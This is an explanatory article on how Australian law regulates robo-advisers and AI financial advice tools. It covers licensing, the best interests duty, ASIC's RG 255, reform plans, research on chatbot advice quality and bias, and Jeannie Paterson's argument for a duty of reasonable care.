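# Jeannie Paterson on regulating robo-advice and automated financial advice

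## What is robo-advice, and how does Australian law regulate it?

A robo-adviser is software that gives a consumer financial advice without the direct involvement of a human adviser. The advice could concern any money matter, from insurance to superannuation (Australia's compulsory retirement savings), but most robo-advisers recommend an investment portfolio and then manage it. Robo-advice has grown in Australia since about 2014, when start-ups and established firms began to offer it. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses and supervises financial services firms, welcomed it. According to ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), or Regulatory Guide 255 (RG 255), only about 20 per cent of adult Australians sought personal advice in 2016, and ASIC thought software might offer the rest a cheap and convenient alternative.

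Jeannie Marie Paterson, a professor of consumer protection and technology law at the University of Melbourne, asks what the law should demand of the firms behind this software. Her two main texts on the subject, both from 2023, are an article, "Making Robo-Advisers Careful?", on the duty to take reasonable care, and a book chapter, *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech*, written with the AI researchers Tim Miller and Henrietta Lyons. The chapter starts from what the tools do, which is fairly modest.

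### How the tools work

A consumer first fills in an online questionnaire about their goals, expectations and tolerance for risk. The software turns the answers into an investor profile and matches it with one of the portfolios the firm already offers. The matching usually runs on an expert system, a set of yes-or-no rules that people devised and programmers coded. For example, a rule might match anyone who needs the money back within three years with the portfolio that has the fewest shares. If the consumer accepts the recommendation and invests, many robo-advisers continue to manage the portfolio and keep it within the limits set for that profile. They often use exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are bundles of investments that trade on a stock exchange like a single share and need little active management. The firm generally charges a percentage of the amount invested and sets a minimum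 investment.

Two people who give the same answers therefore get the same portfolio, and a short menu of portfolios can serve a whole customer base. Paterson and colleagues found no neural networks predicting the share market and no strategy built for one customer alone, although marketing can suggest otherwise, with some descriptions of robo-advice referring to "trading with AI". Unlike a human planner, the investment tools of 2023 did not advise on tax, superannuation or savings.

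Budgeting apps are the other common kind of automated advice tool. They too start with a questionnaire, but they also need the consumer's bank transactions, which they either scrape from the account or receive through a data-sharing arrangement. The app sorts spending into categories, again mostly using hand-coded rules, and shows the result on a dashboard. Some apps also move money into a savings account, pay bills, track credit scores or point out a cheaper electricity or phone provider. Most are free. Their makers earn money from targeted advertising, referral fees, commissions on other firms' products, the sale of data (usually aggregated) and sometimes a cut of whatever the consumer saves by switching providers. These arrangements are harder for consumers to see than a robo-adviser's fee.

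By late 2026 licensed firms were using AI for much of the work that surrounds advice. *How regulation is catching up with AI for AFS licensees*, a survey by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, lists portfolio analytics, investor communications, compliance monitoring and internal workflows. It does not list the recommendation itself, so it is less clear how far machine learning has replaced the hand-coded matching rules.

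The bigger change has happened outside licensed firms, among consumers who ask general chatbots about money. ASIC surveyed 1,127 Australians aged 18 to 28 and found that 18 per cent relied on AI platforms for financial information, while 63 per cent used social media. Yet AI was the source they trusted most, at 64 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Young investors warned on crypto and AI advice*. Across all ages, 41 per cent of Australians trust AI to give financial advice, according to McCrindle research described in Professional Planner's *How AI use is reshaping financial advice consumption* (2026). The same article reports that visitors to Moneysmart, ASIC's consumer website, fell from more than 11 million to around 9.1 million in 2025–26, a fall ASIC links to AI platforms and AI summaries in search results. The Moneysmart figure is weaker evidence than the surveys because people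 who read a search summary haven't asked a chatbot for advice.

### The duties, in the order a firm meets them

Most of the law is in the Corporations Act 2001, which ASIC calls "technology neutral", meaning that the same obligations apply whether a person or a program gives the advice. Paterson and her co-authors only partly accept this, because they doubt that duties written for human advisers squarely address the problems automation creates.

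A firm needs an Australian financial services licence if it carries on a business of giving financial product advice, unless it acts as the authorised representative of another licensee or an exemption applies. Under section 766B, financial product advice is a recommendation or opinion that is intended to influence a decision about a particular financial product or class of products, or that could reasonably be regarded as intended to do so. A firm therefore needs the licence once its software recommends a particular fund. A website that lists the features of various funds, without ratings or opinions, doesn't meet the definition. ASIC has also exempted generic financial calculators, and the regulations exclude advice that only divides a client's money among general asset types.

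Budgeting apps usually don't need a licence. The general consumer law still applies to them, banning misleading conduct and requiring reasonable care and skill, but Paterson and colleagues found that there is typically no statute or regulatory guidance specific to them. An app that began to recommend a named investment fund would need a licence.

Most of the heavier duties depend on whether the advice is personal or general. Advice is personal if the provider has considered one or more of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other financial product advice is general. ASIC illustrates the difference with two imaginary firms. TechCorp's app recommends four model portfolios and lets users choose between them without answering any questions, so its advice is general. Digital X asks clients about their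 finances and goals, then assigns each client to one of a few ETF portfolios, so its advice is personal.

The High Court set a low threshold for what counts as personal rather than general advice in *Westpac Securities Administration v ASIC* (2021). Westpac companies had telephoned customers and encouraged them to move their other superannuation accounts into Westpac's. The callers said that their advice was general, but the court held that it was personal because a reasonable person might expect them to have considered some aspect of the customer's circumstances. Mondaq's legal commentary *Some stories of genies fable and funk* interprets the decision to mean that an AI model gives personal advice if it takes account of just one of the three matters. Any robo-adviser with a questionnaire easily meets that test, even if it carries a disclaimer.

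A computer program cannot carry the duties, so section 961(6) places them on the person who offers the advice through the program when no individual gives it. That person will usually be the company that holds the licence. The licensee keeps the duties even if it outsources the work. In another of ASIC's examples, a licensee hires Company A to build the whole platform, including the algorithm. Company A needs no licence, and the licensee is responsible for every recommendation.

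That provider owes the best interests duty in section 961B, which requires it to act in the client's best interests in relation to the advice. The section also contains a "safe harbour", a list of steps that a provider can take to prove that it has met the duty. In outline, the provider must:

1. identify the objectives, financial situation and needs that the client has disclosed;
2. identify the subject on which the client wants advice, and the circumstances relevant to it;
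3. make reasonable inquiries if the information is plainly incomplete or wrong;
4. decline to advise if it lacks the expertise;
5. investigate products that might suit the client, where a product recommendation is in prospect;
6. base its judgements on the client's relevant circumstances;
7. take any other step that would reasonably count as being in the client's best interests.

A programmer can write code for most of the first six, but the seventh has no fixed content and has caused trouble for human advisers too.

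Section 961G applies to the resulting advice. The provider may give the advice only if it would be reasonable to conclude that it is appropriate to the client, assuming the provider had done the work that section 961B requires. Paterson and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether sorting clients into a handful of categories can satisfy rules that require individually suitable advice. Two related duties require the provider to warn the client when advice is based on incomplete or inaccurate information, and to put the client's interests ahead of its own.

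Section 912A(1)(aa) also requires every licensee to have adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. This is less strict than the fiduciary duty in equity, a duty of loyalty that forbids all unauthorised conflicts and profits. A robo-adviser that recommends only its owner's funds can have a conflict in the range of funds it offers, even if its matching rules are neutral.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001 separately protects consumers who contract for financial services. Section 12ED implies a warranty that the supplier will perform the service with due care and skill. The warranty applies to both personal and general advice, so it is wider than the best interests duty. Paterson's 2023 article is about reasonable care.

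Part 7.8A of the Corporations Act, in force since October 2021, requires the issuer of a financial product to define a target market for it, and requires issuers and distributors to take reasonable steps to keep sales within that market. A distributor that gives personal advice is largely exempt from the reasonable-steps duty because the best interests duty already governs what it recommends. In robo-advice, Part 7.8A therefore matters most for firms that issue the funds in their own portfolios and for tools that give only general advice.

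### What ASIC expects under RG 255

RG 255 explains how ASIC interprets these duties when no human adviser is involved, but it creates no new law. ASIC uses "must" for legal obligations and "should" or "expect" for how it thinks a firm would ordinarily comply, and it invites firms with another method to contact it. A firm that ignores the expectations is more likely to face inquiries.

A human who gives personal advice on investments must generally hold a degree, pass an exam, complete a professional year and follow a code of ethics. Those standards cannot apply to an algorithm, so ASIC requires at least one responsible manager at a robo-advice firm to meet the training and competence standards for advisers. The firm also needs someone who understands the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, though not necessarily its code, and someone who can review the advice it produces.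 One person may fill both roles.

ASIC expects a robo-advice firm to document its algorithm's purpose, scope and design, with decision trees where relevant, and to have a written test strategy. The firm should test the algorithm before the first client receives advice and regularly after that. It should keep records of changes to the algorithm over the past seven years, update the algorithm when markets or the law change, and be able to suspend the service if it detects an error likely to cause loss or a breach of the Act. A suitably qualified person should also check a sample of the advice for compliance with the law.

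ASIC also warns that one flawed rule can harm many clients at once, and that an insurer may treat all their losses as a single claim, with a single limit on what it pays.

The longest part of the guidance deals with scope. Robo-advice is nearly always "scaled" advice, meaning personal advice on a limited topic. A human adviser would explain the limits in conversation. ASIC wants the software to explain at the outset what it does and does not cover, require the client to actively show that their request is within scope, and repeat the limits at key points. ASIC does not accept fine print as a substitute for these steps.

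In one worked example, a client with $7,500 in savings wants an investment portfolio. The tool explains that it advises only on ETFs, not on whether to repay debt or keep a cash reserve. It gives some general information about those alternatives and asks for the client's consent before continuing. ASIC considers this advice to be in the client's best interests.

The tool must also screen out some clients. If it does not cover mortgages, it should say so and ask whether the client wants advice about repaying one. A client who answers yes must leave the tool. A client who gives inconsistent answers should have to correct them, take a call from the firm or leave the tool. ASIC says it is more likely to scrutinise a model that gives every client advice. This test is useful because a regulator can count how many clients receive advice without examining the algorithm.

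In 2016 some critics said the guide set too low a bar, while others said it was too prescriptive. The text offers some support for both views. A firm needs only one manager with an adviser's training, however many clients its tool serves, and it doesn't need anyone who can read the code. But a small start-up has to produce design documents, test plans, change records and sign-offs before it earns any fees, although ASIC adjusts its expectations to the size and complexity of the business.

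The complaint about the low standard seems the stronger of the two. ASIC gives detailed guidance on questionnaires, warnings and records, and asks firms to test whether the advice complies with the law, but it says far less about how good a recommendation has to be. Paterson and colleagues similarly criticise regulators in general for concentrating on what consumers need to provide and understand, and paying less attention to the process that produces the advice.

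The core of ASIC's guide dates from 2016, well before consumers could consult chatbots, and the updates recorded in its document history have not changed it. In June 2021 ASIC adjusted passages on ongoing fees and advisers' training, and in March 2022 it reworded some text to match new rules on reporting breaches.

### A decade of reform, and the duty still in place

The current best interests duty was nearly replaced. In December 2022 the Quality of Advice Review, which the lawyer Michelle Levy conducted for the government, recommended that anyone giving personal advice should owe a duty to give "good advice". Professional advisers would also owe a stricter best interests duty, without the safe harbour. The government took up the review through a programme called Delivering Better Financial Outcomes. Its first statute, in 2024, dealt mostly with paperwork, including a single simplified fee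 document and more flexible rules on financial services guides, according to Money Management's *First Delivering Better Financial Outcomes bill passed*. The minister at the time, Stephen Jones, left the best interests duty for a second round, as ifa's *DBFO bill passes tranche 2 unlikely soon* reported.

In December 2024, Treasury (2024) published the government's plan to remove the safe-harbour steps, clarify that advisers may advise on a single issue, and create a new class of adviser for simple questions. Draft legislation followed in March 2025, but it covered other matters, including a shorter client advice record and prompts from superannuation funds to their members. According to Treasury (2025), the government was still working on the best interests duty.

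Then two managed investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, collapsed, affecting $1 billion of retirement savings held by about 12,000 people. Daniel Mulino, who had succeeded Jones as minister, changed course and announced a new package in August 2026. Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026) gives the details. The government will keep the best interests duty and its safe harbour, and remove only the broadest step, the seventh in the list above. According to Professional Planner's *How the protection of a prudential regulator convinced Mulino to revive DBFO* (2026), Mulino said that the government had considered a "more outcomes-oriented approach" but wanted to retain the benefits of the safe harbour. He hoped for legislation early in 2027 but did not guarantee it. As of December 2026, section 961B therefore still applies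 with all seven steps.

The lawyers Soljo, Nikoloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Treasury unveils measured policy responses to Shield and First Guardian collapses*, call the change "just a minor tweak". They point out that other steps also cause difficulty, particularly identifying the client's relevant circumstances and making inquiries. That objection is strong for robo-advisers. If the open-ended step were removed, a firm would no longer have to guess what else a court might have wanted its software to do. But this would not address the harder problem of whether a fixed questionnaire can detect wrong answers or important omissions.

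The new class of adviser will do little for robo-advice either. These advisers are people, and at first only superannuation funds and life insurers supervised by Australia's prudential regulator may employ them. Banks and ordinary advice firms must wait for a review after three years. Treasury's fact sheet contains no measure aimed at automated advice. Mulino did compare the new advisers with AI, arguing that a member who talks to one of them will nearly always be better off than a member who couldn't get an answer and went to a website or "typed it into AI".

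### Chatbots without a licence

Suppose a woman of 58 tells a general chatbot her income and superannuation balance and asks whether to switch to a particular fund. If it recommends the switch, its reply looks very much like personal advice. The chatbot's maker might object that software has no intentions. According to Mondaq's commentary, that argument is conceivable, but the statutory definition also has an objective limb, which is met if one could reasonably regard the recommendation as intended to influence her. After the Westpac decision, her age and balance are more than enough information about her circumstances.

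It is harder to say who, if anyone, has broken the law. The licence requirement applies to those who carry on a business of providing financial product advice, and section 961(6) applies to the person who "offers" personal advice through a program. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant, and tells users not to treat its answers as financial advice, would deny doing either. That denial might fail, since Westpac's disclaimer did, but Westpac's staff were calling customers about one product, while the chatbot only answers what people ask. No Australian court appears to have decided the point. A licensed firm that offers a chatbot to its own clients cannot make this argument, because its existing obligations cover its use of AI.

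ASIC has been much more direct about social media influencers than about chatbots. It warned 18 influencers whom it suspected of promoting high-risk products without a licence, and its *Template letter to unlawful finfluencer* states that carrying on a financial services business without a licence is an offence. Its statements about chatbots have been aimed mainly at the public. In March 2026 it urged young investors to check information from AI tools, and its corporate plan for 2026–27, as quoted by Professional Planner, warns of "untrustworthy financial information outside traditional firm channels". ASIC does not appear to have said publicly whether the maker of a general chatbot needs a licence when the chatbot recommends a financial product.

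## How can automated financial advice harm consumers?

Paterson and colleagues argue that even the simple rule-based tools of 2023 could harm their users through poor advice that nobody notices, hidden commissions, heavy data collection, bias and exclusion. They also acknowledge that researchers had hardly studied how well the tools served consumers. Research has grown since then, but most of it concerns general chatbots rather than licensed robo-advisers.

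### What consumers would otherwise do

The authors concede that automated advice can be cheap, convenient and consistent. Most Australians also have no human adviser for it to replace. Only 10.4 per cent received professional financial advice in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Adviser Ratings, cited by Gary Anders in an article for CPA Australia. ASIC's older figure of 20 per cent counted people who sought personal advice, so the two figures don't show an exact trend.

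One reason is price, as the median cost of advice has risen 65 per cent in five years to about $4,700, according to an advisers' association cited in Vucago (2026), *AI advice boom highlights urgent need for affordable advice*. Another is the shortage of advisers. Arkinstall (2025) reports in *Hybrid advice key to tackling capacity hurdle* that Australia has only about 15,400 advisers, while the research firm Investment Trends estimated from a survey of 7,549 adults that 15.9 million Australians have unmet advice needs.

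Human advice has its own faults. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes Canadian research in which advisers' own investment preferences explained more of the variation in client portfolios than the clients' age or risk tolerance did. Those portfolios cost about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds. There is also some evidence that robo-advisers help investors. Rossi and Utkus, cited in the Bond University study *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), found that investors diversified better and showed fewer behavioural biases after joining a robo-adviser.

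### Bad advice is hard to notice

Paterson and colleagues call automated advice a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot readily judge its quality even after using it. People turn to a robo-adviser or budgeting app because they lack financial expertise, which also makes it hard for them to assess its recommendations. If a portfolio loses 10 per cent in a year, its owner can't easily tell whether the software chose badly or the market fell. Published rankings don't help much, because they often compare fees, ease of use and how well an app syncs with a bank account, and some include sponsored content. Comparing recommendations with a friend doesn't help either, because each one is supposed to fit one person.

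In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 29 participants try two versions of a chatbot adviser, one that used the preferences it had collected and one that ignored them. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, told the chatbot what that investor wanted, discussed four shares with it and then ranked them. Rankings made with the personalised version had a correlation of 0.31 with a financial expert's scores for the same investor, against 0.11 with the other version (1 would be perfect agreement). Yet participants rated the two versions about equally on six of seven questions, including those on trust and satisfaction, and differed only on whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed.

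The personalised chatbot did the most damage when it captured half or fewer of the investor's preferences. The correlation was then −0.23, so participants tended to favour the wrong shares. It rose to 0.48 when the chatbot captured more than half. In a second comparison, with 31 participants, an extroverted chatbot led to worse rankings than a conscientious one (0.12 against 0.26), but participants were more willing to use the extroverted one.

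This study is small, but it gives good support to the credence-good argument. The 60 participants came from a university and had no money at stake, and the chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably misread fewer preferences, but it is less clear that users would be better at noticing its mistakes.

Paterson and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published by Stefan Angel in 2018, in which adolescents who used a smartphone budgeting app checked their bank balance more often than a control group. The app had no significant effect on their financial knowledge, whether Angel measured it objectively or asked them to rate it themselves. Paterson and colleagues also claim that such apps may not increase long-term savings, and they rely on two news reports for this.

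A second opinion would make the problem less serious, but it is unclear how many users get one. The chapter also cites Brenner and Meyll, who found in 2020 that replacing human advice with robo-advice was most common among investors worried about fraud by human advisers. These investors seem unlikely to ask a human adviser for a second opinion. Recent Australian surveys are more encouraging. The Financial Services Council, an industry body, found that 44 per cent of digital advice users aged 55 to 59 were likely to seek financial advice within a year, against 13 per cent of non-users. But people who take an interest in their finances may use both digital advice and human advisers, and many who intend to see an adviser never do.

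### How good and how consistent are the answers?

Even if users can't detect bad advice, they may not be getting much of it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for spending and investment advice in their own words. They then simulated the lives of people who followed advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 while facing random changes in pay, employment and market returns. For each simulated year, they took a request written by someone similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, updated its figures, and gave it to the model.

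The results were mostly favourable. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while many of the real respondents had saved very little. Nearly everyone in the simulation also owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. But the advice relied on round-number rules of thumb, let the mix of assets in portfolios shift with the market, and led people to cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to avoid it. A newer OpenAI model and one from Google gave similar results.

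Inconsistency is a bigger problem. Advisers of all kinds ask clients how much risk they will accept, and people's answers change. In a US panel of 3,712 households, 41 per cent chose a different answer from the same four options two years later. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models the details of 800 households from this panel, changing only the risk answer from the person's first to the one given two years later. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the identical question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

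Some of that movement is justified, since people's attitudes to risk do change, and this panel spanned the 2008 financial crisis. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for discounting a noisy measurement:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two rounds (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other known facts predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33. So when a client's answer moves by one level, their underlying attitude has probably moved by about a third of a level. Allowing for this would shrink the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The calculation assumes that a model's response to an answer labelled "very reliable" shows how its advice depends on the client's true attitude.

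The audit covered chatbots, but any robo-adviser that ties the portfolio closely to one questionnaire answer will have the same problem. ASIC's guidance on inconsistent answers wouldn't catch it, because each answer can be consistent with the rest of the form on the day. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues found that a single clarifying question, after which the client corrected the answer, cut the swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. They measured unstable recommendations, not financial losses.

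Advice also depends on which chatbot a person uses. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented client profiles, five times each, asking them to choose between portfolios with 30, 60 or 90 per cent in shares. The models differed significantly in how much risk they chose overall for the same clients, which someone who consults only one chatbot would not see.

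### Commissions inside the rules

Software can be more consistent than a human adviser and still favour whoever pays the firm. Paterson and colleagues point out that a firm can code commissions into the process that produces the advice. Every customer then gets the same bias, which makes it harder to notice. Feng and colleagues describe two other ways to bias advice: revenue-sharing with affiliates, and sign-up questions designed to sell premium services. Paterson and colleagues also suspect that some budgeting apps exist largely to hold people's attention so that the provider can market credit cards and other products.

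These conflicts are well understood, but nobody appears to have measured what they cost the customers of Australian robo-advisers. Choukhmane and colleagues show how the problem could arise with chatbots. Fewer than 3 per cent of their respondents mentioned a specific investment by its ticker symbol, yet GPT-5.2 recommended Vanguard products in 7 per cent of its answers and iShares products in 3.4 per cent. The study reports no payment for these recommendations, but if a chatbot's maker started selling placements, users would have little way of telling.

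### Data as the price of advice

Privacy law relies heavily on firms telling people what data they will collect and getting their consent. Paterson and colleagues argue that this does little for users of automated advice, because they get the service in exchange for their data. Someone who wants an app to sort their spending has to share their transactions, so the firm can easily meet the consent requirement. The terms commonly also let the firm use the data for marketing and to improve the services of related companies.

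Giving up personal data for automated advice may still be a fair trade. The authors cite evidence that consumers, particularly younger ones, will exchange data for cheaper and more efficient financial services. They object that people can't judge the exchange when they don't know how good the advice is. The data argument therefore depends partly on the credence-good argument, because consumers get more from the exchange when the tool is better. Vucago reports that research for the Super Members Council, a superannuation industry body, found that Australians worry about the privacy and security of AI financial information. This is evidence of concern, but the actual harm from data collection by advice tools remains unmeasured.

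### Bias and exclusion

An advice tool can be biased even if none of its rules mention sex or race. Someone has to decide which purchases a budgeting app treats as essential. If the app classes menstrual products as discretionary spending, it will wrongly suggest that many women could cut back. A robo-adviser could similarly misread a career break. These examples are illustrations, and the paper doesn't identify an app that works this way.

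Researchers have directly measured some bias in chatbots. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of diversified stock funds to men than to women. To find out why, they took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added a label such as "I am a man". The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. Labels for race made almost no difference. Over a simulated life, people who followed the advice given to men's requests had around 5 per cent more wealth at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to women's.

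Other studies found different patterns. In the Bond University experiment, only Claude's recommendations depended on gender, and only Gemini's depended on ethnicity. Gemini gave non-White clients slightly more conservative portfolios than otherwise identical White clients. A University of Georgia study tested seven chatbots on three scenarios. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, although all seven chatbots gave everyone the same retirement withdrawal rate (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*). A chatbot's answers can vary by chance, so three scenarios are weak evidence about any one chatbot. The Bond results deserve more weight because they are based on 15,000 recommendations.

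Automated advice tools may also have nothing to offer people on low incomes. An investment tool is useless to someone with no savings, as is advice to cut discretionary spending to someone who buys only essentials. Firms also have little relevant data on these customers and little prospect of profiting from them. Paterson and colleagues therefore doubt that the market will produce suitable tools, such as ones that advise on affordable loans, without government support. A poorly suited tool could harm people by encouraging them to overcommit or giving them a false sense of security. Paterson and colleagues also worry that the availability of advice apps will reinforce the idea that individuals are responsible for their own financial hardship.

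The evidence on exclusion mostly concerns age and confidence. In PwC's *The advice gap needs AI, but not every member is ready* (2026), 68 per cent of Australians aged 61 to 79 said they would not use an AI tool for financial advice, compared with 19 per cent of those aged 18 to 28. Recouvreur's *The hidden stress behind Australia's AI money revolution* (2025) describes Macquarie University research which found that complex interfaces and opaque algorithms can leave users of automated advice anxious and unsure. The lead researcher, Farida Akhtar, warns of a digital divide that would leave older people and less experienced women investors behind.

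Researchers have paid less attention to low income. Bakshi and colleagues included only households with at least $5,000 in financial assets, and the lowest earners were under-represented in Choukhmane and colleagues' sample. The claim that automated advice fails poorer people is plausible, but these studies are a weak test of it.

### Why the errors are hard to detect

Paterson and colleagues think three features of automated advice make its errors especially hard to detect and correct. One is opacity. The hand-coded rules of a typical robo-adviser can be understood, but firms have commercial reasons to keep them private. With a chatbot there is also a technical obstacle, because it has no list of rules to read.

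Personalisation also makes errors harder to detect. When advice is supposed to reflect one person's circumstances, a bad result could be bad luck, a flaw that affects many customers, or a breach of the firm's legal duty. A customer who sees only their own case can't tell which. As ASIC warned, a flawed rule can harm many customers. Each may see an ordinary-looking portfolio, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares their cases.

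The argument is convincing from the customer's perspective, but less so from an auditor's. Human advisers can be opaque too, and the Canadian clients probably didn't realise how closely their portfolios followed their advisers' own preferences. Bakshi and colleagues note that software, unlike a human adviser, can be given the same client again with only one answer changed. They did this with 77,014 requests. A regulator could test a robo-adviser the same way without seeing its code, as long as the firm let the regulator run the tool.

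## What does reasonable care require of an automated adviser?

In "Making Robo-Advisers Careful?", Paterson (2023) starts from the long-standing duty of professional advisers to take reasonable care. For financial advisers, that duty overlaps with the best interests and suitability rules in legislation. She considers how to interpret these duties when a program gives the advice on credit, budgeting, insurance or investment.

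Paterson argues that reasonable care must still address the familiar risks of human advice, which may serve the adviser's interests or suit the client poorly. It must also address the risks of automation. The consumer may misunderstand the tool, the tool may misinterpret the consumer, and the model behind the advice may be inaccurate, opaque or biased. Professional Planner's *Law reform will struggle to keep place with robo-advice development* (2023) quotes her warning that "biased or inaccurate data or ill-fitting algorithms" can produce poor, unsuitable or discriminatory advice.

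Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a portfolio's gains or losses don't settle whether the firm that recommended it was careful. Australian negligence statutes tell courts to weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it and the usefulness of the activity. Automation changes that calculation because one error can affect many clients. Nobody would expect a firm to spend $50,000 to prevent a human adviser's misjudgement that costs one client $500. But if a programmer writes the same misjudgement into a rule that sorts 20,000 clients, the loss is $10 million and $50,000 of testing looks cheap. Paterson's additional precautions therefore don't depend on a stricter legal standard for software.

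### A career break, step by step

Paterson and her co-authors give the example of a robo-adviser that treats time off work for childrearing as a sign of precarious employment. They do not develop the example, so the facts and legal analysis below have been added to illustrate it.

Suppose Anna, who is 40, left paid work for three years to raise her children and has since spent two years in a permanent job. She wants to invest $20,000 until she is 65. The questionnaire asks how many of the past 60 months she spent in paid work, and she answers 24. A rule labels anyone with fewer than 36 months "unstable income" and lowers their risk profile by one level. The tool therefore recommends a portfolio with 30 per cent in shares instead of 60 per cent. If the two portfolios earned 3 and 4 per cent a year after inflation, she would retire with about $42,000 instead of $53,000.

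Anna's answer to the questionnaire is true and complete. The safe-harbour step on making inquiries applies only when information is plainly incomplete or wrong, so the firm could argue that it didn't need to ask her anything more. The step on identifying relevant circumstances helps her more, because her permanent job clearly affects how much risk she can take. Reasonable care also applies to the design of the question. A careful firm would have asked about her current job and the reason for the gap, and tested the form on people with career breaks before launching it. It would also have told her what the question was for. *Good or Bad Robots* (2022) points out that customers don't always know how their answers affect the advice.

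When it sets Anna's profile, the firm must base its judgements on her relevant circumstances, but the rule uses a past childcare gap as a crude proxy for them. Before using the rule, a careful firm would have looked for evidence that such a gap predicts a future loss of income. It could also have tested the tool on pairs of invented clients who were identical except for the gap, and checked how often the rule lowered women's profiles compared with men's.

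Paterson and colleagues note that bias has mainly been a matter for human rights law, although they think a decision based on historical prejudice may also be unconscionable or unfair under consumer law. Anna could also argue, without having to prove discrimination, that the firm failed to take reasonable care because the rule predicts badly and the firm never checked it. But if the data showed that people with childcare gaps do lose income more often, this argument would be much weaker, and she would have to rely on discrimination law.

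The advice must be appropriate to Anna. A portfolio with 30 per cent in shares isn't absurd, and a reviewer who opened her file would see a client with an "unstable income" and a cautious portfolio to match. The reviewer would therefore have to check whether the firm had classified her income correctly, as well as whether the portfolio suited that classification. A careful firm would also tell Anna that it had treated her income as unstable, and why, so that she could correct it. The separate duty to warn about incomplete or inaccurate information probably wouldn't help, because the information she gave was complete and accurate.

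So far the firm has been careless but not disloyal. If the cautious portfolio contained the firm's own cash fund and earned the firm a higher fee, the duty to put Anna's interests first would also apply, and a fiduciary duty might too.

### An open duty or detailed rules?

Paterson accepts that regulators could write prescriptive standards for robo-advice, but she argues that law reform is slow and that rules aimed at a new technology may be out of date almost as soon as they take effect. She suggests that the "open-textured duty of reasonable care" may be more effective at making firms respond to foreseeable risks before they cause harm.

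An open duty has the advantage of becoming more demanding as knowledge grows. Now that Bakshi and colleagues have published their 2026 results on unstable answers about risk, a firm that asks no clarifying question will struggle to call the problem unforeseeable, even though the law hasn't changed. An open duty can also cover new kinds of tool. In 2023 Paterson told Professional Planner that robo-advisers would probably soon incorporate large language models, which would allow more personalised recommendations but amplify the risks. Detailed rules written for fixed questionnaires would have suited such tools badly.

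The duty of care would still apply to a system that keeps changing after its launch, but firms would find it harder to know when they had met it. A firm can test a fixed rule thoroughly before the first client uses it, but a tool that changes with new data needs repeated testing, and the duty doesn't specify how much. Financial Newswire describes a report for ASIC that raises the question of whether accountability and suitability obligations will remain workable as automated portfolio management becomes more adaptive.

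It is already uncertain what reasonable care requires of simpler tools. *In Robo Advisers You Trust*, by the American law firm Gunster, says that guidance from the US securities regulator does not, and probably cannot, specify how many follow-up questions a robo-adviser must ask each investor. A court would normally compare a firm with a competent provider, but robo-advice firms keep their rules private, so the court would have little known practice to compare them with.

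Case law doesn't help much either. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) seems to be the only decision directly on whether a duty of care covers a chatbot's statements, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The Canadian tribunal in that case said that it did, but cited no further authority. Australian robo-advisers do owe a statutory duty of care, so the uncertainty is mainly about what that duty requires.

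A closer precedent is *ASIC v Cassimatis (No 8)* (2016), which involved human advisers who followed a standard model. Degeling and Hudson (2018) discuss the case in *Financial Robots as Instruments of Fiduciary Loyalty*. The court found that directors had breached their own duty of care to their company by causing or permitting it to give investors inappropriate advice, using a model meant for almost every circumstance. The case suggests that directors can't avoid responsibility by pointing to a standard process, but it doesn't establish how much testing that process needs.

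Another objection is that a duty of care gives consumers a claim only after they have lost money. If shares fall sharply, Anna's cautious portfolio protects her and she has no loss to claim, although the firm was just as careless. If shares rise, her loss builds up over 25 years and may never be large enough to justify the cost of suing alone.

A class action would make more sense where one rule has harmed thousands of clients. Two partners at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons told Money Management in 2025 that, to reduce the risk of a class action, a licensee should make sure its tool can access enough information and warn users at the start.

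Opacity makes a breach harder to prove, but how much harder depends on the technology. Anna can't see the rule that lowered her profile, but once a court orders the firm to disclose it, an expert can read the rule, correct it and rerun her answers to show which portfolio she should have received. That is better evidence than a human adviser's memory of a meeting. An expert would find this much harder with a machine-learning model or a chatbot, but if the firm had no records of testing, that would still be evidence that it had been careless.

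### ASIC's action over Lime FS

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2019, the Sydney licensee Lime FS voluntarily closed two automated advice tools after ASIC raised concerns, according to ifa's *AFSL forced to shut down robo-advice tool* (2019). One tool, from Plenty Wealth, covered budgeting, life insurance, tax, investment and superannuation. The other, from Lime Wealth, advised on matters such as setting up a self-managed superannuation fund and buying property with superannuation.

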